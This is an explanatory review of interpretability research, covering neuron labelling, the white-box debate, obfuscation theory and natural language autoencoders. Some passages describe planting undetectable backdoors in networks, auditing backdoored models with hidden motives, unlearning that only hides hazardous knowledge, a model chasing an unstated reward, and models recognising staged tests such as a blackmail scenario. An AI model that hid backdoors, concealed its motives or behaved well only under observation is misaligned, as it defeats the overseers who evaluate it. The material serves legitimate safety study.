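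An older result shows how much measured interpretability depends on the test. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in one kind of language model, and for 60% after a change to the activation function. The change may also have hidden some features more deeply.

The figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, count poles, not neurons. Each neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Even those neurons may have two jobs, one for each sign. The second neuron in the three-feature example has B at its positive pole and C at its negative one, so it would pass perfectly, even though the example was built to have superposition.

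Weak activations also make it harder to say what a neuron responds to. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Someone who counts only the strong responses will label it "the Titanic", but including the weak ones may suggest several topics. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices, calls the audits of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and advises against taking any single score too seriously.

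Nanda thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher, calling the essay little more than a hunch.

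Nanda's criticism is strong because people are good at finding something in common between any two things. If labels can be as varied as "V shape", "a feeling of righteousness about a bargain" and "things connected with the Titanic", one will fit almost any short list of examples. The remedy, which worked for the cat-and-car neuron, is to test each label on examples that nobody used to choose it. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns and describes each pattern separately. In three open models, its descriptions matched the activations better than single-pass explanations did.

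IBTimes UK reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" sums up the view Cammarata was attacking, answered the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions. As thezvi interprets him, the essay made Yudkowsky only slightly less pessimistic about the dangers of AI.

### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

The technical paper that followed in November relies less on counting meanings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions, then gave the descriptions to another model and tested what it could do with them:

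- It could tell passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
- It could guess a neuron's activations token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and used these guesses instead, they recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.

These are much better tests than asking whether a label sounds right, but they are easier to pass than they may seem. A passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah, so 95% doesn't mean that the descriptions are precise. The 73% applies only where activations are strong, and leaves 27% unexplained.

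Tigges and colleagues argue that the strong activations are the ones that matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. By the Chinchilla formula, however, cutting training compute to about a quarter would also raise a loss of 1.94 by 2.9%. The comparison is rough because Qwen is a different model, but it suggests that the weak activations together do something useful.

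inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has many more neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high. A person who wants to follow what the model does with one word has more to read in the larger model, even if each neuron is easier to read.

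Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations serve only a few functions, which one short description can cover. This claim is weaker than "every neuron means one thing", and the evidence for it is better.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Most of this work starts with what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what happens as a result of its firing. They wrote the paper as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic published it on 23 November.

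In a transformer, each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, w. When active, the neuron multiplies w by its activation and adds the result to the list of numbers the model keeps for the current word. Very different inputs can activate the same neuron, but it always adds some multiple of w.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, is active when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics have little in common besides the name "John", which the neuron makes more likely in the model's output in both cases. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John.

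Shone and Dunlap used this approach to test three reasons why researchers had moved away from neurons. The first was that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The second was that the same numbers might mean different things in different layers, making a signal hard to follow through the network. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers.

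The third reason was that models spread facts over many neurons. This turned out to be true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be readable without being in any one place, just as you can follow how an adding machine carries the one even though several wheels are involved.

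The 1% figure doesn't contradict Nanda, because it counts neurons that add unrelated concepts on the same occasion, not neurons that play different parts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find the meaning of w. The lens estimates how a change inside the model affects its eventual output, as thezvi explains in *No Space Like J-Space*. Its results are words, so it may miss contributions that no word describes.

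### From named neurons to a whole network

Even if researchers correctly named every neuron in a network, they couldn't tell from the names alone which function the network computes. In the XOR network, changing one outgoing weight changed the function from "exactly one" to "at least one", but both hidden units kept their meanings.

A list of names therefore has to include the connections, and there are far more of those. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs. Nanda's worry about completeness applies here too. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, in combination with one for socks, might form part of a plan to take over the world, and a reader could not guess this from either name.

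This also helps explain why estimates of how much people understand differ so widely. Cammarata says all but 2% to 4% of neuron poles in one model are understood to some degree, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Someone could accept both figures, taking Cammarata's as a count of labels and Hilton's as an estimate of how much of the computation anyone can explain. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how much of the computation can be explained, so Hilton's number is best taken as a judgement that the share is tiny.

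At ten words each, descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons would run to about three million words, too much for one person to take in, and GPT-2 XL is small by current standards. Lillicrap and Kording expected something like this when they argued that any description short enough to grasp would leave out much of what makes a network work. Cammarata's results, if they hold up, suggest that the long description would consist of readable sentences, which a person could consult like an encyclopaedia, but they don't refute that argument.

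Cammarata expects the task to get easier as it goes on, as with a jigsaw or a crossword, because each neuron that people understand limits what its neighbours can mean. He thinks that understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the part someone cares about, such as deception. This is plausible, and AI agents could do most of the labelling. But he describes as highly speculative the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs. Crossword solvers also know that somebody designed the puzzle and that it has a solution, while people reading a network know neither of these things about it.

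People may not need to read every description to understand a narrower behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons control subject-verb agreement in a model. A person can read 100 descriptions in a few minutes and test the result by altering those neurons.

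In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that early researchers had the larger aim of explaining known safety problems, finding new ones and perhaps anticipating problems in models that nobody had yet built. Successfully describing how neurons respond to ordinary text doesn't guarantee any of these. Tigges and colleagues can predict a neuron's activation in an existing passage, but developers want to know what the model will do with prompts that nobody has thought of.

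In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are already useful for safety work. Neurons chosen for their meanings generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using these neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. So reading the neurons gave no clear advantage when people already had labelled examples.

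Reading neurons was more valuable when people didn't know what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models scored lower on questions about it, but most of the forgetting methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. A developer who knew only the training recipe and the test scores would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone.

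## The dispute over calling neural networks white boxes, 2023 to 2026

Developers routinely change what a neural network does without reading any of it. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, used this fact to argue for optimism about AI safety. Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* opposed a moratorium on AI research, partly on the ground that neural networks are "white boxes" to which people have "full read-write access".

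### The case for optimism

The argument starts by comparing neural networks with brains. Parents can observe almost none of the activity in a child's 86 billion neurons, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. A network's developers, by contrast, can choose any score and use *backpropagation* to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect it. They then use *gradient descent* to change all the weights at once in the direction that improves the score.

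Access to a network's internals greatly reduces the computation needed to train it. Suppose the developers of a model with 70 billion weights could only adjust the weights and watch the output. To learn the effect of each weight, they would have to change them one at a time, which would take 70 billion extra runs for a single training step. Backpropagation calculates all 70 billion effects with about as much computation as three runs.

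The counting network for XOR shows how this gives control without reading. Its output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −2. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. Suppose a developer wants 1 instead, so that the network computes "at least one". If the error L is the squared difference between the output and 1, then

∂L/∂v₁ = 2(0 − 1) × 2 = −4
∂L/∂v₂ = 2(0 − 1) × 1 = −2

With a step size of 0.1, v₁ becomes 1.4 and v₂ becomes −1.8. The output for (1, 1) is now 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, as the developer wanted, and nobody had to know what h₁ and h₂ stand for. But the output for (1, 0) has risen from 1 to 1.4. Someone who had read the network would have changed only v₂, from −2 to −1. Training v₁ and v₂ on all four inputs would lead to the same solution, so nobody needs to read the network here, provided that the score covers everything the developer cares about.

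Belrose also argued that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick". If a network secretly planned to kill people, the planning would not improve its score, and because gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions, training would almost surely make such planning less likely. Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, repeated the argument in the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

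The claim about tricks is weaker than the rest. Suppose the counting network had a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5), with an outgoing weight of 100. For the input (3, 3), this unit would add 100 to the output. Its activation would be 0 for all four training inputs, so the calculated effect of each of its weights would also be 0, and training would not change them unless it penalized large weights. Such a penalty would gradually shrink the 100, which is one way to make Belrose's point about simplicity. Emergent misalignment is a less artificial problem. Fine-tuning taught GPT-4o to write insecure code, as the researchers intended, but also made it malicious on other subjects.

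### What Byrnes disputed

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, replied in December. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, proposed that everyone drop both "white box" and "black box" and accept two facts:

- If a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to give a satisfying, intuitive answer to why it didn't output "banana".
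- Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain.

Byrnes contrasted the language model with an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure. The aeroplane's designers could probably find the cause fairly quickly, and certainly wouldn't need decades.

In an earlier exchange with Belrose, Byrnes had asked what an ordinary software engineer would call a terabyte of compiled code, which anyone can inspect bit by bit. Byrnes expected most to say it was closer to a black box. Belrose answered that a network is easier to work with than compiled code, because gradient descent can shape it to do what people want. Byrnes pointed out that a system can be easy to change but hard to understand, or the reverse. A black box could have plenty of knobs on the outside,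 while a simple thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted but takes only 30 seconds to understand.

Much of this dispute is about words. Belrose and Pope used "white box" to mean access, while their critics used "black box" for a system that nobody can read, and a large language model fits both definitions. Pope later wrote that the argument was about gradients giving better control than methods that don't use them, even to someone with no idea how the system works inside, and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Belrose didn't dispute the "decades", and thought no complete description of a language model would ever be intuitive, because it is too complex to hold in one's head.

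However, Belrose's first essay had also said that people can "analyze and manipulate" networks however they want at essentially no cost. This is roughly true of manipulating them but not of analysing them, since researchers can spend months on a small part of one model. Two disagreements about facts also remain once everyone has agreed on the terms:

| Question | Belrose and Pope | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
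| Can developers see and change every weight? | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone quickly explain a given output? | No | No |
| Is control through gradients good enough without reading? | Yes, probably | Unsure for systems like today's language models |
| Will the most powerful AI learn as language models do? | The argument mostly assumes so | Probably not |

Some advantages of access depend on how a system learns. Belrose and Pope stressed that researchers can reset a network's memory and repeat an experiment exactly. A brain-like system would keep changing its weights while it worked, so it would no longer be quite the system that researchers had tested. Controlling its inputs would also achieve less, since it could learn new things just by thinking, as people do. Belrose replied that continual learning is known to be less stable, but that the instability should harm a system's abilities as much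 as its good behaviour, so developers would notice.

They also disagreed about whether the human example is reassuring. Belrose described the brain's reward system as a crude white-box method, because it directly changes the brain's circuits and reliably produces traits like empathy and parental instinct. Belrose reasoned that since the reward system does this with simple signals, developers should be able to do at least as well. Byrnes agreed that the signals are probably simple but was not much reassured, because nobody knows what they are. Training a chatbot on people's ratings approximates the preferences of human adults, which result from those signals and a lifetime of learning.

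Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, accepted that having the weights is a reason for hope, but thought that slow progress in interpretability research undermined that hope. Soares also thought that people who learned to read networks would find ways to make them more capable before they found ways to make them safe, a worry that access to the weights doesn't settle.

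### Telling officials that the problem was solved

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in a 2023 briefing, and later the British Parliament in evidence, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black box problem. The firm did not name the advancements. The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, were among those who signed the statement.

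Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recount what followed in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against the development of superhuman AI, so they have a reason to publicise the mistake, but two of the people responsible for it have acknowledged it.

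The firm said these advances ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". Publishing a model gives outsiders access, but they still have to read it. Anthropic's best-known result of 2023 covered one layer of 512 neurons in a small language model.

For comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant, because they wouldn't have put in a number they couldn't explain. Before the work on neurons in late 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that interpretability research was between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needed to be.

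They also praise a 2024 result from the laboratory Transluce. Language models at the time often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, and Transluce's researchers examined a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, as it made this mistake. Some of the strongest activations were in parts of the model that usually respond to the 9/11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

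Gradient descent could also have corrected the answer, if developers had fine-tuned the model on examples of decimal numbers, but it wouldn't have shown them that dates were involved. Knowing this, they could test the model further by asking about 0.9 and 0.11, since neither is a date or a verse. If the model still got that wrong, the error must have another cause, perhaps the numbering of software versions, where 0.11 also comes after 0.9. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but noted that finding such a fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

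### Whether a readable intelligence is possible

In 2025 the argument turned to whether building AI differently could have avoided the problem. One old hope, associated with MIRI, was to write intelligence as a short, elegant program that its programmers fully understood. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) thinks that a fairly short program for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself, and "eventually it looks like noise".

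One of Wyeth's reasons is a theorem that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in 2006. The complexity of a sequence of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any predictor, one can construct a contrarian sequence, in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor never learns it. If a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, its contrarian sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program that prints the contrarian sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

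The theorem is less decisive for real AI than it sounds, because real-world data isn't chosen to contradict the predictor. A system that only has to learn the patterns that actually occur might be much simpler.

Wyeth also argues from data compression. If a compressed file still contained a pattern, someone could use it to make the file shorter, so a file that is as short as possible looks random. Real networks are far from that limit, since researchers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation" and concludes about safety only that a short starting program may help people choose what the system aims for, but does not guarantee that they will understand what it becomes.

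Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in August 2025 by asking where an AI would store the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers write such facts into the source code, they will need an enormous number of them, with exceptions for cases such as muddy tyres, and the code will be too long and tangled for anyone to follow. If they write a learning program instead, its code can be short and clear, but the facts will end up in whatever it learns, as they did with GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. Byrnes therefore asked what alternative Yudkowsky had in mind when complaining of "giant inscrutable matrices".

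This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons, and it shows convincingly that a capable AI must be big, but not that it must be unreadable. A telephone directory contains far more than anyone could memorise, but people can look up any entry because they know how it is arranged. Some of those who replied to Byrnes had hoped for a learning program that would likewise store its billion concepts in a known format. Others would accept an unreadable store of facts if the part that sets goals and makes decisions were separate and clear. Language models offer neither, since nobody chose the format of their concepts, and their knowledge and decision-making are mixed together in the same weights. But Byrnes's argument about tyres does not rule out other designs.

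Dean Ball's *On AI "Black Boxes"* (2024) had given a more general reason to expect limits. Ball, who writes about AI policy, regards neural networks as *emergent orders*, systems that become organised without anyone organising them. The economist Friedrich Hayek described markets this way, and Ball adds crystals, evolution and brains as examples. Such systems keep whatever works and follow no plan, so there may be no plan for an investigator to recover. Ball was responding to US senators who wanted AI to be explainable in high-risk uses, and he warned that rules requiring perfect explanations would age badly.

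A reader objected that an emergent order adapts itself, which describes a network in training but not the finished network, whose weights are fixed. Ball answered that the finished network is a frozen emergent order and may be just as hard to understand. But being frozen does make it easier to study, because a researcher can run the same network repeatedly and change one activation each time, which an economist can't do with a market.

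Ball also relies on Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do faster than by running it. It is hard to know when this applies. The formula from population biology that Stein and Raidl used, next x = 4x(1 − x), seems a good candidate, since small differences in the starting value soon lead to completely different results. But it has a shortcut. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is

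sin²(2ⁿθ),

so anyone can jump straight to step ten. The starting value still has to be very precise, but nobody has to work through the steps in between. Neural networks might have similar shortcuts that nobody has found, at least for some of their behaviour. Ball leaves room for this, expecting that engineers will make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though perhaps never perfectly so.

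### Code that resists reading

Cryptography offers firmer results on what complete access can reveal. A login program can store a scrambled version of a user's password instead of the password itself, scramble whatever the user types in the same way, and compare the two. Someone with the whole program can follow every step and explain exactly how it works. But if the password is strong, they have no practical way to work out which input will open the account.

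In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues asked whether programmers could go further and hide everything. They wanted a method of *obfuscation*, or deliberate scrambling, that would leave a program working but make its code no more informative than running it as a black box. They proved that no method can do this for all programs. In simplified form, the proof uses two programs:

- Program C outputs a secret number b if its input is another secret number a. For all other inputs it outputs 0.
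- Program D takes a program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

A person who can only run C will almost never find a, so C looks like a program that always outputs 0. A person who has C's code can feed it to D and get a 1, which shows that C does not always output 0. This works no matter how thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because the scrambled program still has to run. So for some programs, having the code is always more useful than having Ashby's record of inputs and outputs, which supports Belrose's view that access matters.

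Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs but work differently, nobody should be able to tell in a reasonable time which one they have after obfuscation. This is easy for XOR, because one can replace any program that computes it with the same four-row table. For a program with 300 yes-or-no inputs, the table would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first general method in 2013. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai presented one that is secure if several well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believed.

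If that assumption holds, no practical method can work out, for every program, which algorithm its author used. Ordinary neural networks may still be readable, since training isn't designed to hide anything, but a saboteur might hide something deliberately. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described how a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor in certain simple networks whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. The developer picks these weights so that they look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the network's decision about any input by altering the input slightly.

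Under a similar assumption about hard problems, an inspector who has all the weights and all the training data can't tell in a reasonable time whether the backdoor is there. This is a problem for the glass box claim as well as the white-box argument, because the data, architecture and objective are exactly what the developer says they are, and only the choice of random numbers was dishonest.

### Several readings that all pass

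Even without a saboteur, complete access may not single out one explanation, as Méloux and colleagues found with their small XOR network. It had only 18 connections, so a computer could try all 2¹⁸ (262,144) ways of keeping some and dropping the rest.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* tests the two main strategies for explaining a network. Some researchers first find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, then work out what the units in that part mean. Others start with a possible algorithm and search the network for places that might run it. Both strategies produced several incompatible explanations with perfect scores, and even a single algorithm could be located in different parts of the network.

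The counting network for XOR is simple enough to show how this happens. Suppose that a reader must give each hidden unit a yes-or-no meaning, and has decided that h₂ means "both inputs are 1". There are still two ways to read h₁:

| Input | h₁ | "At least one is 1" | "Exactly one is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | No | No |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 2 | Yes | No |

If h₁ means "at least one", the network computes "at least one, but not both". If h₁ means "exactly one", h₁ already gives the answer and h₂ adds nothing. There are 12 ways to sort the values of h₁ and h₂ into yes and no. Eight of them fit all four inputs, and these reduce to the two readings in the table if swaps of "yes" and "no" are ignored.

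An experiment can decide between the two readings by copying the value h₁ = 2 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0), where h₂ is 0. The network should now output yes on the "at least one" reading, but no on the "exactly one" reading, because there 2 means the same as 0. The output is 2, which fits the "at least one" reading if anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Méloux and colleagues used this kind of test on whole algorithms, scoring them by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's. In their larger network, different algorithms reached the maximum score of 1. Larger networks can have spare units, so two algorithms may fit in different places.

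Having several explanations of the same network may not matter. Méloux and colleagues make the practical suggestion that an explanation need only support prediction and control. Belrose had said something similar in reply to Byrnes, comparing a network to a poem, which can have different interpretations that are useful for different purposes. People also often accept several explanations of one thing, for instance when a doctor and a chemist both explain how a drug works, but those explanations answer different questions, and Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that were supposed to answer the same one.

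This is a good answer when the rival explanations make the same predictions about every case people care about, but it is less reassuring when nobody knows whether they do. For example, "it refuses harmful requests" and "it refuses requests that resemble its safety training" might predict the same chatbot behavior on every test but different behavior on a new kind of harmful request. An engineer who has found only one of these explanations won't think to try that kind of request.

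### What makes an explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more from an explanation than *behavioural faithfulness*, which means giving the same outputs as the network. They also want *explanatory faithfulness*, which means that the explanation's intermediate steps closely match what the network computes at each layer. "Take the difference between the inputs" is behaviourally faithful to the counting network on the four XOR cases. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because for (1, 1) its first step gives 0, while the network's hidden units are at 2 and 1.

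They hold that a mechanistic explanation should be about the network itself and what really happens inside it, should describe step by step how causes lead to effects, and should be possible to prove wrong. It should also compress, so that people can recover or predict many observations from a short description, as they can calculate every position of a pendulum from one equation and its starting point. Compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it.

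Ayonrinde and Jaburi also believe that a network has a single ideal explanation, which researchers try to approach. Méloux and colleagues' results don't refute this, but they show that a perfect score on current tests doesn't prove that anyone has found it. Explanatory faithfulness also depends on the inputs tested, so an explanation can match a network closely on ordinary text and fail on unusual inputs.

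Ayonrinde and Jaburi put knowledge of how a network came about in a different category. They compare a network judged only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle. People can have reasons to trust an oracle, such as its track record or some knowledge of its training, but these do not explain why a particular answer is true. The comparison fairly describes what the glass box claim offers someone who wants to rely on a network's answers. It is less fair to the claim as an account of behaviour, since the fact that all the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow does explain why a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf.

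In a companion 2025 paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared approaches to interpretability by the qualities that philosophers of science value in explanations, such as simplicity and the ability to unify different facts. They found *compact proofs* promising. In this approach, which Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers use their reading of a network to prove a guarantee about its performance. A better reading should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

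For instance, someone may want to be sure that the counting network never outputs more than 1 for inputs of zero or more. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many inputs. But someone who has read the network can prove it, because the output depends only on the sum s of the two inputs. If s is at most 1, the output is s. If s is greater than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is less than 1. The proof holds whether one interprets h₁ as "at least one" or as a count.

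## Translating a model's inner states into words, 2020 to 2026

A proof like this is possible because the network has only nine numbers. Nobody can write one for a large language model, and a person investigating an odd answer usually wants only a few plain words about what the model was working on at the time. Since 2020 researchers have built tools that turn activations directly into such words.

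### The logit lens

After a transformer's last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the list of numbers for the current token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model is likely to write next. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied this final step to the lists from the middle layers. The method, called the *logit lens* because the scores are known as logits, ranks the words the model would be most likely to write next if it stopped at that layer.

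The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the numbers in the same way as the last one. For example, a model might have just two numbers in its list, with the final step scoring "cat" by the first and "dog" by the second. A middle-layer list of (0, 3) would look like "dog", but if the later layers swap the two numbers, the model will write "cat". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the logit lens is useful in practice but becomes less reliable in earlier layers.

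### From activations to text and back

A ranking of single words can't express much. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which writes whole paragraphs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns by rebuilding activations, but it has to pass them through ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

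1. Record the model's list of numbers at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers.
2. Insert the list in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and give this to the *verbaliser*, a modified copy of the model. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the *reconstructor*, a second modified copy, which produces a new list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared distance between the new list and the original, and use it to train both copies.

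The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, and the verbaliser learns by trial and error. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

The researchers report quality as

1 − (average error)/(average error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

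The score does not require a description to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, such as one that uses the number of commas to carry information. In some early experiments, the text turned to gibberish while the score improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on readable summaries of text. They also checked for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

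Another Claude model wrote the summaries, following a prompt that asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The verbaliser therefore began by imitating one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### Editing the description

Anthropic had already used attribution graphs to study how Claude rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though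 some of the lines were garbled.

So the words in a description correspond, at least roughly, to something that affects the model's output. This is weaker evidence that the model had already planned "rabbit", because pushing the model towards mice might produce a mouse in any poem.

Another experiment largely avoids that problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and altered the activation at a single token to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not added the word "odd" or any number. The result is fragile, because small changes to the prompt affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the set-up didn't seem to work in the public version of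 the model.

NLAs have also helped considerably with a harder task, in which an automated auditor tries to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

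### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers often test a model's behaviour in staged scenarios. In one, an AI assistant learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. If a model recognises the staging, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but the suspicion could also affect their behaviour without appearing in the output.

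To look for it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and ran the NLA on them. A language model then searched the descriptions for direct references to a test or benchmark. One such description was enough for the transcript to count. Here are some of the results for Opus 4.6:

| Source of the transcripts | Share with a sign of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
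| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Anthropic's coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

The two positive transcripts from internal use were conversations about designing evaluations. The share was above 5% for 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

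These percentages are a poor measure of how often the model actually recognises a test. If the method gave a false alarm on one token in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts when it checked 50 tokens in each, and about 39% when it checked 500. But such false alarms should affect real conversations too, so the difference between 26% and under 1% needs another explanation.

Recognition of a test is a good candidate, because the figures also changed in experiments. Adding a direction associated with evaluation to the model's activations raised the figures, and subtracting it lowered them. Rewriting test questions to sound like messages from real users lowered the figures or left them the same, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing situations, but that a figure of 20%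 does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

The method also missed clear cases. In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it. Random sampling explains part of this, since the relevant sentence was usually a small fraction of a long response. But even descriptions of activations right next to that sentence did not mention a test.

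### Invented details

One description of the carrot couplet referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Mistakes like this are common. When the Opus 4.6 NLA described activations from a text about Korean history, it mentioned a particular royal chronicle that the text did not name.

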